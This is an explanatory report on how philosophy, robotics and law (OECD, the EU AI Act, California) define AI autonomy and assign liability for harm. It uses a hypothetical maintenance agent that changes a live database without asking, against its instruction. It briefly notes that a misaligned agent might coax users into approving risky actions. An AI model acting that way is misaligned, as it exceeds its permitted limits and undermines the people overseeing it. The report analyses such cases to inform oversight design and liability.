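# AI autonomy in policy: a property of the system or a design choice by its developers

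## What it means to call a machine autonomous

In artificial intelligence and robotics, autonomy usually means the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. A car that steers itself has some autonomy, and so does a program that works through a list of coding tasks while its owner sleeps. Legislators, regulators and courts now rely on the word when they decide which systems a rule covers and who pays when a system does harm, but they use it in different senses. Some treat autonomy as a feature of the system that testers can measure. Others treat it as a setting chosen by the developer (the person or firm that builds the system) or the deployer (the person or firm that puts it to use). The difference matters in court because a company may try to argue that a machine with its own autonomy acted independently of the company, whereas a setting is the choice of whoever set it.

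### Three senses of one word

Some of the confusion over the word "autonomy" predates computers. The word comes from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law), and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy: Normative*, it first described self-governing city-states.

In the eighteenth century, Immanuel Kant applied the idea of autonomy to the human will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), he argued that people who choose their actions by reasons must regard themselves as free, meaning that nothing outside the will determines what they do. Since the will still needs a law to guide it, that law must come from the will itself. It may take no content from desires or circumstances, so it has to be a law for everyone. Kant's categorical imperative therefore requires people to act only on maxims (personal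 rules of action) that they could consistently will as universal law. The opposite of autonomy is heteronomy, or obedience to a law from elsewhere. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* explains that Kant counted a person's own inclinations and feelings among the outside influences. By this standard, a machine that perfectly carries out its owner's orders is fully heteronomous, even when nobody supervises it.

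A less demanding sense comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. People have first-order desires, such as to smoke or to sleep, and second-order desires, which are desires about their desires. Frankfurt is most concerned with wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on that desire, so, as course notes from Pomona College put it, the addict's will is not the will he wants to have. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and later writers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin developed a similar idea in *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), where a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him. By 1988 Dworkin had dropped this condition, partly because people plainly have traits that are their own but that they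 do not approve of. According to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he now required, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire.

Two objections to these accounts apply to machines. The first is that if a second-order desire makes a first-order desire one's own, something must make the second-order desire one's own too, and appealing to a third-order desire starts an endless regress. The second is that a hypnotist could implant both desires. A developer who trains a chatbot to express certain values, and to endorse them when a user asks, looks rather like the hypnotist. The comparison does not settle whether the chatbot's values are its own, since parents and teachers also shape values that nobody would call implanted. But it shows that a system's endorsement of its aims is weak evidence that those aims are its own.

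Moral autonomy, in the broad sense used here, means governing oneself by principles or values that are one's own. Philosophers usually reserve the term for Kant's idea and call Frankfurt's and Dworkin's ideas "personal autonomy". For questions about machines, one label can cover them all, because each concerns where an agent's principles come from and whether they are its own.

Roboticists define autonomy much less strictly. *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* cites a typical definition of autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan, and act toward a goal without external control. The goal may come from the robot or from someone else. Another review, *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, counts a robot as fully autonomous even when a human chose its task, as long as the robot performs each action by itself. This is operational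 autonomy, and it is what "autonomy" on its own means in the rest of this report.

Operational autonomy and moral autonomy can each exist without the other. A thermostat has operational autonomy and no moral autonomy, while a conscientious clerk who must get every letter countersigned has moral autonomy but very little operational autonomy. Problems arise when someone infers one from the other. Many philosophers tie a person's autonomy to moral and legal responsibility, so a judge or a newspaper reader who is told that "the system acted autonomously", which may be true in the roboticist's sense, could conclude that the system is to blame.

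Policy documents also use "autonomy" to refer to people. Respect for human autonomy is the first of four principles in the European Commission's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI. In *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, Prunkl (2023) found that such documents often leave the term undefined or differ on what it means. Some focus on manipulation and others on people losing the power to decide. A single policy may therefore seek to protect human autonomy and limit machine autonomy without contradiction.

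### The property view and the design view

On the property view, autonomy is a feature of the system itself that testers can measure and that may grow with the system's abilities. *Governance of Artificial Agency and AI Value Chains* (Casanovas and Noriega, 2026) reports several definitions of this type. The roboticist George Bekey defined autonomy as the capacity to operate in the real world for extended periods without external control. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a standard AI textbook, defined it as an agent's capacity to learn what it can to make up for partial or incorrect prior knowledge.

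The best argument for the property view is that giving a system permission to act does not give it the ability to do so. A pocket calculator cannot run a warehouse, however long it is left alone. The same reasoning applies to AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, often many in a row, through tools such as a browser or a code editor. If two agents are given the same task, tools and freedom, and one stalls after ten minutes while the other finishes by morning, the difference must lie in the agents. Also, if a developer sells one model to a thousand deployers, all of them receive the same abilities and tendencies, including any that nobody wanted. A regulator who inspected only the deployers' settings would miss these.

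On the design view, the people who build and deploy a system choose its level of autonomy. A firm can let an agent send emails or have it save drafts for a human to send, and the agent's capability, meaning what it can do when allowed to try, is the same either way. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, took this view of drones and other unmanned vehicles in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). It concluded that designers fix a machine's independence, because the machine's information, computing time and algorithms limit what it can do. Kevin Feng and colleagues have since argued that an AI agent's level of autonomy is also a design decision, separate from its capability.

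In its strongest form, the design view treats a system's abilities as design choices too. A developer decided to train the AI model for long tasks and connect it to tools, and a deployer decided to switch it on. Any independence the model shows therefore results from human decisions, and the law has long experience in dealing with people who make decisions.

The design view has a weakness, though, because a developer can cause a feature without choosing it. The Board was writing in 2012 about software whose limits programmers had largely written by hand. Developers of large language models instead train them on examples and feedback, and some of the resulting tendencies surprise even the developers. The design view is right that these tendencies come from the developers' work, but the developers may not have intended them.

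The two views are compatible, because the property view is about where the autonomy lies and the design view is about who set it. A knife's sharpness, for example, is a property of the knife, since it consists in the shape of the edge, which is the same in a drawer as in a hand. It is also the work of the cutler who ground the edge. An intrinsic property can be designed or unplanned, and so can one that depends on the surroundings.

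| | Somebody planned it | Nobody planned it |
|---|---|---|
| **In the thing itself** | Knife: the sharp edge. AI agent: the skill at writing code that its training aimed at | Knife: a flaw in the steel. AI agent: a tendency to skip requests for approval during long tasks |
| **In its surroundings** | Knife: a locked drawer. AI agent: software that blocks each action until a person approves it | Knife: a child within reach. AI agent: a password that someone left in a folder the agent can read |

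The rows matter to the engineer making a repair, because retraining a model and changing its settings are different jobs. The columns matter for blame, but they don't settle it, since a knife maker may be responsible for a flaw he didn't plan if he should have caught it. So a company that shows that a property of its system caused an accident may still be at fault. Likewise, proof that people designed the system doesn't show that its settings are the only possible source of danger.

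### Autonomy as a relation

The comparison with the knife fails in one respect. A knife is equally sharp whoever is nearby, but the same is probably not true of autonomy. On the relational view, a system is autonomous only in relation to a task, a setting and the people around it. This view conflicts with the property view about where autonomy lies, while the design view is compatible with both.

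The Defense Science Board argued for a relational account in the same 2012 document. It described autonomy as a capability that enables a larger system of humans and machines to accomplish a mission, and objected to treating it as "an intrinsic property of an unmanned vehicle in isolation". On this account, any capability that people delegate to the machine counts as autonomous. The Board had reviewed many Pentagon-funded schemes that ranked machines by "levels of autonomy", and it recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them. A mission consists of many functions, several of which may run at once, and each can divide the work between human and computer differently. A drone might hold its course unaided while its camera waits for an operator's command. In the Board's view, such a drone is at more than one level, and a single number for the vehicle hides this.

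The Board had an interest in reassuring readers that humans supervise every autonomous system to some degree. It believed that the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy, and it partly blamed popular images of computers taking uncontrolled action. The claim about supervision is best read as a description of the equipment of 2012. The argument from simultaneous functions does not depend on that claim and has held up better.

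A year later Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), took up the Board's findings and divided autonomy into self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself in a task, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers were capable of more self-sufficiency than the agency let them use. Because a mistake could have ended the mission, NASA had a sizeable team of engineers manage them in detail. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. They call the opposite error over-trust, when people let a machine run freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities.

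They add that self-sufficiency depends on the situation. A household thermostat does its narrow job well without help, but nobody designed it to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. They conclude that autonomy is an "idealized characterization" of how machine, work and situation interact, not a discrete property of a system or a kind of technology.

*Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* summarises the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's account, in which an agent that depends on another agent for a task is not autonomous from that agent with respect to that task, though it may be for other tasks. *Autonomy* (2020), a guide from the University of Queensland's law school, applies the same idea to aircraft. A simple autopilot gives an aircraft autonomy in holding course and altitude, but not in take-off or refuelling. The guide also distinguishes between measuring autonomy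 by how often the pilot has to intervene and by how general the pilot's instructions can be. For example, "fly to Brisbane" leaves more decisions to the machine than a list of coordinates and speeds. An aircraft could score high on one measure and low on the other.

A defender of the property view can reasonably reply that if the task, the setting and the people are held fixed, any remaining variation is due to the machine. Tests of agents work this way. The reply succeeds, but the result is then a score for this agent at these tasks under these conditions, and it may not hold elsewhere. The Board later gave ability more weight. Its 2016 definition, which Casanovas and Noriega quote, still begins with the delegation of a decision to an entity that acts within set boundaries, but adds that an autonomous system must be able to compose and select courses of action for itself. Under this definition,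 a system bound by fixed rules is merely automated, so a thermostat would seem to pass the Board's 2012 test but not this one.

In a 2016 analysis, the legal theorist Giovanni Sartor and the computer scientist Andrea Omicini distinguish a system's capacity to achieve a task on its own from its "being entrusted" with that task. They warn that a mismatch between such aspects of autonomy can lead to malfunctions and liabilities.

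### One model on three days

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent needs approval for every step. When it proposes a command, a program blocks the command until an employee reads it and clicks "yes". The agent may be very capable, but its level of autonomy is low.

On Tuesday evening the employee turns off the approval step and goes home. The agent works all night and has repaired forty faults by morning. Its level of autonomy has risen steeply, although the model's weights are exactly the same and only the setup around it has changed. The design view describes this case well. The property view still explains why the repairs were good, since a weaker model with the same freedom would have done them badly.

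On Wednesday the employee, a little nervous, writes an instruction telling the agent to ask before it changes anything in the live database, but she does not turn Monday's block back on. Late at night the agent runs into an obstacle and changes the live database without asking.

The model is the same as on Monday, but the instruction is new and the block is still missing, so the difference again lies outside the model. This is only part of the explanation, because a different model with the same instruction might have stopped and asked. The tendency to continue without asking was presumably in the model all along, and on Monday the block would have kept it from having any effect. An investigator could check this by running Wednesday's task again, once with the block restored and once with another model. If the developer had replaced the model with a new version on Wednesday afternoon, the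 investigator would also need to run the old version, since the change might then lie in the model. She would also have to check the wording of the instruction, because misreading a vague instruction is a different fault from disregarding a clear one.

In the examples that Bradshaw and colleagues give, people grant self-directedness to a machine or withhold it. Their account does not emphasize that a machine can exercise more than anyone granted. On Wednesday, the employee set one level of self-directedness, and the agent operated at a higher level that nobody had chosen. The employee did choose to rely on an instruction when she could have used a block. That was a decision to run a risk, and the law has rules for such decisions.

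### Who answers for the harm

Suppose Wednesday's change destroyed a customer's records. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that only people are held responsible for consequences, and in law "people" includes companies. Which person or company is responsible depends on a few legal ideas.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The customer would argue that a careful company would have kept the block in place. The claim would then depend largely on foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have expected the kind of harm that occurred. For this, the company need only have been able to predict that an unattended agent might damage data, not the exact command it would run.

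Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm whether or not they took care. The customer would still have to show that the defendant's product or activity caused the harm, but evidence of careful testing would be no defence.

Vicarious liability makes one party, typically an employer, legally responsible for a wrong that another, typically an employee, committed in the course of the work. Its usual form requires a wrongdoer whom the law recognises as a person, which software is not.

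For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove criminal intent, a guilty state of mind such as purpose or knowledge. Moral autonomy is relevant again here, because whether a system has aims of its own bears on whether it could intend anything. That question hardly matters for strict liability. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in cases where no person was careless or intended the harm. In such a gap, someone seems to deserve blame for the harm, but no person meets the conditions for being blamed.

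Readers who see the word "autonomous" in a statute, an accident report or a company's defence should therefore first ask whether the writer meant moral or operational autonomy, and for which task. They should then ask who set the level of autonomy (the developer, the deployer, the user or nobody in particular), whether the system did more than anyone had allowed, and who was held responsible for what it did.

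## How the OECD, the European Union and California define autonomy

Few laws explain where a system's autonomy comes from, but the wording of a definition can suggest an answer. The phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" implies a designer, which fits the design view. The phrase "varies in its level of autonomy" mentions only the system, so it sounds more like the property view. Both kinds of wording come from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries that agree on common policy standards. The OECD defined "AI system" in 2019 and revised the definition in 2023. Drafters in the EU, the US government and California have borrowed from one version or sometimes both.

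### Two deletions in the OECD's text

The OECD's 2019 definition described an AI system as a machine-based system that made predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of "human-defined" objectives. Its second sentence said that AI systems are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Member countries removed both phrases in November 2023. In the revised definition, which the OECD's *What is AI?* shows with the edits, the objectives are "explicit or implicit", and the second sentence reads: "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment."

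The revision removed the mention of the designer from one sentence and of the human from the other, but the reason given for the first deletion does not suggest a new view on whether autonomy is a design choice. The OECD explained that readers could take the old sentence to mean that a single system's autonomy changes over time. The new sentence makes clear that autonomy varies between systems. The revision also introduced the term "adaptiveness" for change after deployment.

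Some systems do change in autonomy, like the maintenance agent that needed approval for every step on Monday and worked alone on Tuesday. The OECD did not have to rule this out, because its definition only has to separate AI systems from other machines, and an agent that always needs approval is still an AI system.

The second deletion, of "human-defined" as a description of objectives, is more substantive. The OECD now recognises several overlapping types of objective. A developer may write the objective directly into the software, as with a game-playing program, or write only rules, such as one that makes a car stop at red lights, without stating the underlying aim of avoiding accidents. A large language model picks up objectives from the text it learns to imitate, and the OECD notes that its engineers may not know what those objectives are. A recommender system may learn its users' preferences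 only by interacting with them. "Human-defined" hardly describes the language model's objectives, though it does describe the game-playing program's. The main weakness of the design view is that developers can cause a feature without choosing it. By dropping the phrase, the OECD acknowledged this weakness for objectives but not for autonomy.

### Delegation and responsibility

Four months after the revision, the OECD (2024) published an explanatory memorandum that defines autonomy as how far a system can "learn or act without human involvement", which is close to the usual definition in robotics. The memorandum then adds a condition, "following the delegation of autonomy and process automation by humans". This condition restores much of the human role that the OECD seemed to remove when it deleted "designed to operate".

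This definition is circular, because it explains autonomy as something a system has once humans have delegated autonomy to it. It is also ambiguous, since "following" can mean "after" or "in accordance with". The difference matters for the maintenance agent, which changed the live database on Wednesday without asking, against its instructions. If autonomy has to be in accordance with a delegation, that change was not an exercise of autonomy, which is hard to accept because it was the most independent thing the agent did all week. "After" is the better reading. It means that a person always started the process, but the system may have gone beyond what the person allowed.

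The OECD similarly holds that an AI system's objectives, even implicit ones, always trace back to a human who began its development, although some systems develop sub-objectives or set objectives for other systems. This establishes a human cause, but not that anyone chose the result or could have foreseen it.

The OECD deliberately left liability out of its definition. It writes that responsibility for AI systems and their harmful effects "ultimately rests with humans", and individual jurisdictions remain free to regulate as they choose. On this view, the AI system itself isn't responsible for harm, but courts would still need national law to divide liability among the developer, the deployer and the user.

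### Who borrowed which words

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, defined AI systems in its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. The framework came out before the OECD revised its definition, and cites the OECD's 2019 text as one of its two sources. NIST kept "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" but dropped "human-defined" before the OECD did. Its definition refers to "a given set of objectives" without specifying who sets them. NIST is now revising the framework, but the changes that the White House requested in July 2025 concern misinformation, diversity and climate change, not autonomy.

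The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, nine months after the OECD's revision, and its definition combines the OECD's old and new ones. The European Commission's *Article 3* page includes "explicit or implicit objectives" and the verb "infers", both from the OECD's 2023 text. But Article 3(1) also covers only a system that is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", a phrase the OECD had just removed. The legislators wrote in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps readers interpret an EU law, that they wanted close alignment with international organisations. The same recital, on the European Commission's *Recital 12* page, explains the phrase about design by describing what AI systems have and can do, namely "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to operate without human intervention.

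California's lawmakers combined the texts differently. In section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, artificial intelligence is an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. The same definition describes the system as one that "varies in its level of autonomy". The first phrase is also in NIST's framework, and the part about inferring outputs is also in the OECD's revision.

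| Definition | Words on autonomy | Words on objectives |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "human-defined" |
| NIST, 2023 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "a given set of objectives" |
| OECD, 2023 revision | "vary in their levels of autonomy" | "explicit or implicit" |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "explicit or implicit" |
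| California Civil Code | "varies in its level of autonomy" | "explicit or implicit" |

California's phrase resembles the OECD's revised one, but the OECD wrote that different systems vary, while California wrote that a system varies. This change brings back the reading that the OECD had tried to prevent. Taken literally, it means that a program whose level of autonomy never changes is not artificial intelligence under California's definition. A court would probably reject that reading, because it would exempt any product with fixed settings, and nothing in the section suggests that lawmakers wanted this. The slip is still a reason not to base a theory of autonomy on a verb in a statute, since drafters copy, shorten and adjust each other's sentences and may have no view on the philosophical question.

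### The European Commission's guidelines

In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a longer explanation of Article 3(1), the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). Paragraphs 14 to 21 cover autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the fullest official account of what the EU means by autonomy.

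Parts of the account fit the view that autonomy is a property of the system. Paragraph 15 describes inference, the capacity to work out from an input how to generate an output, as "key to bring about" a system's autonomy. According to paragraph 19, the reference to autonomy emphasizes a system's ability to interact with its environment, whatever technique its makers used.

Other parts fit the design view. The Commission places systems on a range from those designed for purely manual operation to those that can run with no human involvement. Only the manual extreme falls outside the definition. Human involvement may be direct, through manual controls, or indirect, through automated controls that let people "delegate or supervise system operations". The Act uses the term "provider" for anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and brings it to market or into service under their own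 name. Under paragraph 21, providers should take the level of autonomy into account when they plan human oversight and other ways of reducing risk.

The Commission doesn't comment on treating autonomy as both a property of the system and a design choice, but the two ideas are compatible. A developer builds a system that can infer, which makes some independence possible, and people decide how much of that independence to use. Paragraph 18 combines both ideas when it describes a system "designed with the capability to generate an output" that no human has exactly specified.

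That phrase also means that the Act requires little autonomy. A system that waits for a person to enter every input still qualifies if it produces the output by itself. *How to define an AI System under the AI Act*, by the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), applies this to ChatGPT. The user has to write a prompt, but nobody specifies the precise answer, so the chatbot has some independence of action. The maintenance agent would therefore have met the test on Monday, when it could do nothing without an employee's click.

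Conventus Law's *EU*, a commentary from the law firm Linklaters, criticizes this part of the guidelines, arguing that autonomy seems to come from philosophy and has no technical meaning that a lawyer could apply. Most computer programs run without intervention once written, just as a word processor needs no continuing help from Microsoft. If running unaided counts as autonomy, the requirement excludes almost nothing.

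The Commission's examples support the complaint. It excludes from the definition a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores positions by fixed rules, because the program does not learn from data. It also excludes machine-learning models that predict network traffic so that a satellite can allocate bandwidth, because they only make an established method more efficient. Nobody chooses the chess program's moves for it, so the Commission cannot be excluding it for a lack of autonomy. The deciding criterion is inference. The OECD would apparently classify the chess program differently, since *What is AI?* uses Deep Blue, a chess computer that worked on broadly the same principle, to illustrate how an AI system can reason its way to good moves from rules that humans supplied.

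Autonomy has a clearer role in the Commission's discussion of outputs. A recruitment system may recommend a candidate for people to evaluate. According to paragraph 57, the recommendation becomes a decision if someone arranges for it to take effect automatically. The software and its ranking of the candidates may be identical in both cases, but the employer has changed the level of autonomy by removing the recruiter.

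### Human oversight under Article 14

The recruitment system also illustrates Article 14, under which a provider's duties depend partly on the system's level of autonomy. The article covers high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design and develop these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, whether they arise from the intended use or from "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

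Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build a measure into the system, where this is technically feasible, or identify one for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people in charge of it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
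- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or a similar procedure.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where legislators consider it disproportionate.

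Suppose a provider sells the recruitment system as an aid for human recruiters, and an employer connects it to an email program that sends the rejections. The employer has raised the level of autonomy. But the provider could probably have foreseen that some customers would do this, so it should have considered this when planning the oversight. It might make the software require a named person's confirmation for each rejection, or instruct employers to have a recruiter check the results. The first is much harder for an employer to skip.

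Matching oversight to a system's level of autonomy is complicated because oversight changes that level. A confirmation step, for example, is a safeguard that also makes the system less independent of humans. A provider that assessed autonomy after adding the step could conclude that the system needed little oversight, but that would be a poor reason to remove the step. It makes more sense to assess what the system would do without safeguards before choosing them.

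It is also unclear how an inspector would check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive empirical studies. A checklist could confirm that the recruitment system has an override button, but only a study of recruiters at work would show whether they ever press it when the ranking is wrong.

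An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed Article 14 from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those for hiring, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems already on the market by those dates will generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The amendment did not change the definition in Article 3(1), which has applied since February 2025.

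### A model's level of autonomy in Annex XIII

The phrase "level of autonomy" appears again in Annex XIII of the Act, but without "designed to". The Commission uses this annex to decide whether a general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model inside a chatbot or agent, should count as posing systemic risk even if it has not crossed the Act's automatic threshold. A systemic risk is one that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU.

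The Act lists seven criteria, according to the text published online by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Most concern size or reach, such as the number of parameters, the computation used in training and the number of registered users. Under point (e), which covers "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", the Commission is to consider how many tasks the model can do without further training, how well it adapts to new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability", and the tools it has access to.

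The EU's AI Act treats autonomy as a property of the model, which evaluators assess alongside its other abilities, regardless of anyone's intentions. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's level of autonomy or its use of tools "can be decisive" in designating it as a model with systemic risk. The provider of a designated model must manage its systemic risks, including those from the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents.

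The last item in point (e), access to tools, fits the heading less well. It is a design choice rather than a capability, because somebody has to connect the tools. The drafters seem to have counted it as a capability, perhaps because evaluators encounter a model's capabilities and its tools together.

Under the EU AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. A model without them does not act, so to measure its autonomy an evaluator has to build a temporary system around it, with a task, some tools and a time limit. Another evaluator with better tools might record a higher score for the same model.

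The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models takes more account of this. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers have to examine sources of risk beyond a model's capabilities, including its propensities, such as a tendency to make things up, and its affordances, roughly what its surroundings allow it to do. Loss of control is one of four risks that they must always assess. A provider that follows the code therefore has to look at both the model and its setting, as an investigator would have had to do after the maintenance agent changed the live database.

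### What would change if "designed to" disappeared

It is hard to think of a system that the Act would newly cover if legislators deleted "designed to" from Article 3(1). The definition would then include systems that operate with varying levels of autonomy and meet its other criteria, even if nobody designed them to act independently. But a developer who builds a system that infers has already designed it to produce outputs that no human specified, and the Commission's guidelines require no more autonomy than that. The system therefore meets the autonomy requirement whether or not it also acts independently in ways its developer didn't plan.

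The deletion would also leave companies' duties unchanged, because those depend on other terms in the Act. A company has duties as a provider if it puts the system on the market under its own name, or as a deployer if it uses the system under its authority. How heavy those duties are depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to carry no duties under the Act, and an estimate from the time of the original proposal put the share at 85%. Whether these systems count as AI makes little difference. According to the Linklaters commentary, the vague definition may not matter in practice, since the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI.

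The word "designed" matters more in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Without that word, a provider could more easily argue that the customer was responsible for arranging oversight after the sale.

Under Annex XIII, the Commission considers a model's level of autonomy, whether its developer intended it or discovered it afterwards. This is the right approach, because a model that can work unsupervised for days poses the same risk either way. If the Commission had to consider only the level of autonomy that a model was designed to have, a developer could answer a worrying test result by showing that nobody had planned it.

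Adding "designed to" to California's definition might help some defendants. A company whose product had behaved in ways nobody planned could argue that the product fell outside the definition, and so outside the same section's ban on blaming the AI's autonomy for the harm. The argument would be weak if the courts set the threshold as low as the European Commission does, but nothing in the present wording supports it.

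One ban in the EU's AI Act covers behaviour that a developer did not intend, without using the word "autonomy". Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned the sale of systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such material is the system's intended purpose. It also applies if the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such material a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks adequate safeguards. A developer who never wanted its image generator to do this can therefore still break the law, even if it proves that the ability emerged in training.

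## Setting an AI agent's level of autonomy

The OECD compared 18 sources for *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). Most of their definitions of an AI agent included objectives, outputs and autonomy, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. A summary on the OECD's website, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment "with a degree of autonomy". It uses "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that pursue complex objectives over longer periods. Neither description covers who decides the degree of autonomy.

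### One agent at five levels

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is, and should treat autonomy as a deliberate choice instead of an inevitable result of better models. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Their whole argument depends on the word "designed", which makes little practical difference in the EU's definition of an AI system.

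They separate autonomy from capability, which is how well an agent performs on tests, and from agency, which is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An "intention" here need only be some impetus to act. Agency depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it has a lot of autonomy if it processes figures all day without supervision. An agent with many tools has more agency, but less autonomy if it keeps asking its user for feedback.

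The "user" in this definition is whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI agent. If a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent, the chatbot is the medical agent's user. A medical agent that checked every step with the chatbot would have low autonomy by this definition, even if no human saw the exchange. The usual definition, which refers to human involvement, works better for questions of liability, because a court needs a person or company to answer for the result.

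To show that autonomy can vary on its own, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose model, tools and computer stay the same. It can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a graphical interface. A user asks it to help them understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent can handle this request in five ways, each named after the user's role.

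| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Plans and runs the whole project |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads and summarises reports while the user analyses the data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, or takes over a task |
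| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the research, and asks which topics to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but cannot take over |
| 4 | Approver | Chooses the sources, data and report format, and stops only for logins, obstacles and sign-off | Supplies passwords, and approves or rejects actions |
| 5 | Observer | Produces the full report and works around any obstacles | Reads the activity log, or shuts the agent down |

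The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is fairly subtle. A Level 3 agent might ask the user what the report should contain, while a Level 4 agent would pick a casual document with bullet points and ask the user to confirm it.

The five versions are sketches, which Feng and colleagues did not build. But they are enough to refute the claim that a more capable agent must be more autonomous, because the agent has the same abilities in every row.

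At Levels 3 and 4, however, the developer's choice does not fully determine how autonomously an agent acts. A Level 4 agent should stop before consequential actions, but Feng and colleagues concede that the agent may have trouble identifying them. They also worry that a misaligned agent, whose objective conflicts with its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

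*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) distinguishes checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint is a pause at a fixed step, whatever the agent has produced. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, based on its own assessment. The maintenance agent had a checkpoint on Monday. On Wednesday it had only an instruction to ask, so whether it stopped depended on the model. Both methods are design choices, but a developer who relies on escalation leaves part of the agent's level of autonomy to the model's judgement.

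### Certifying a level

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent can operate. The body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a company. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case" arguing that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher. This would resemble a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The body would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for a revised agent or a better case.

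Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment. A developer who gave the agent a new tool for changing databases would need to renew the certificate, though a minor update might get a faster review.

A developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, but the agent may behave above that level, as the maintenance agent did on Wednesday. Feng and colleagues' definition obscures this possibility, but they accept it in practice by proposing tests and evidence. These would be unnecessary if autonomy were purely a design decision, because the developer could just announce the level.

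Their method for finding an agent's level is an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator sets a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. An agent that reaches the pass mark is at Level 5. If it fails, a standby user, who may be a person or another AI agent, starts to approve and reject actions as at Level 4. If the agent still fails, the user gives advice as a Level 3 consultant would, and so on until the agent passes. The agent's level corresponds to the least user involvement it needed to pass.

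This method largely measures what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, whereas the definition is about self-directedness. Suppose two shops each run a customer-service agent without user involvement. One agent passes the evaluation alone and scores Level 5, while the other passes only with constant help and scores Level 2. The weaker agent is the more worrying of the two, since it runs without the help it needs, and a certificate placing it at Level 2 could badly mislead customers.

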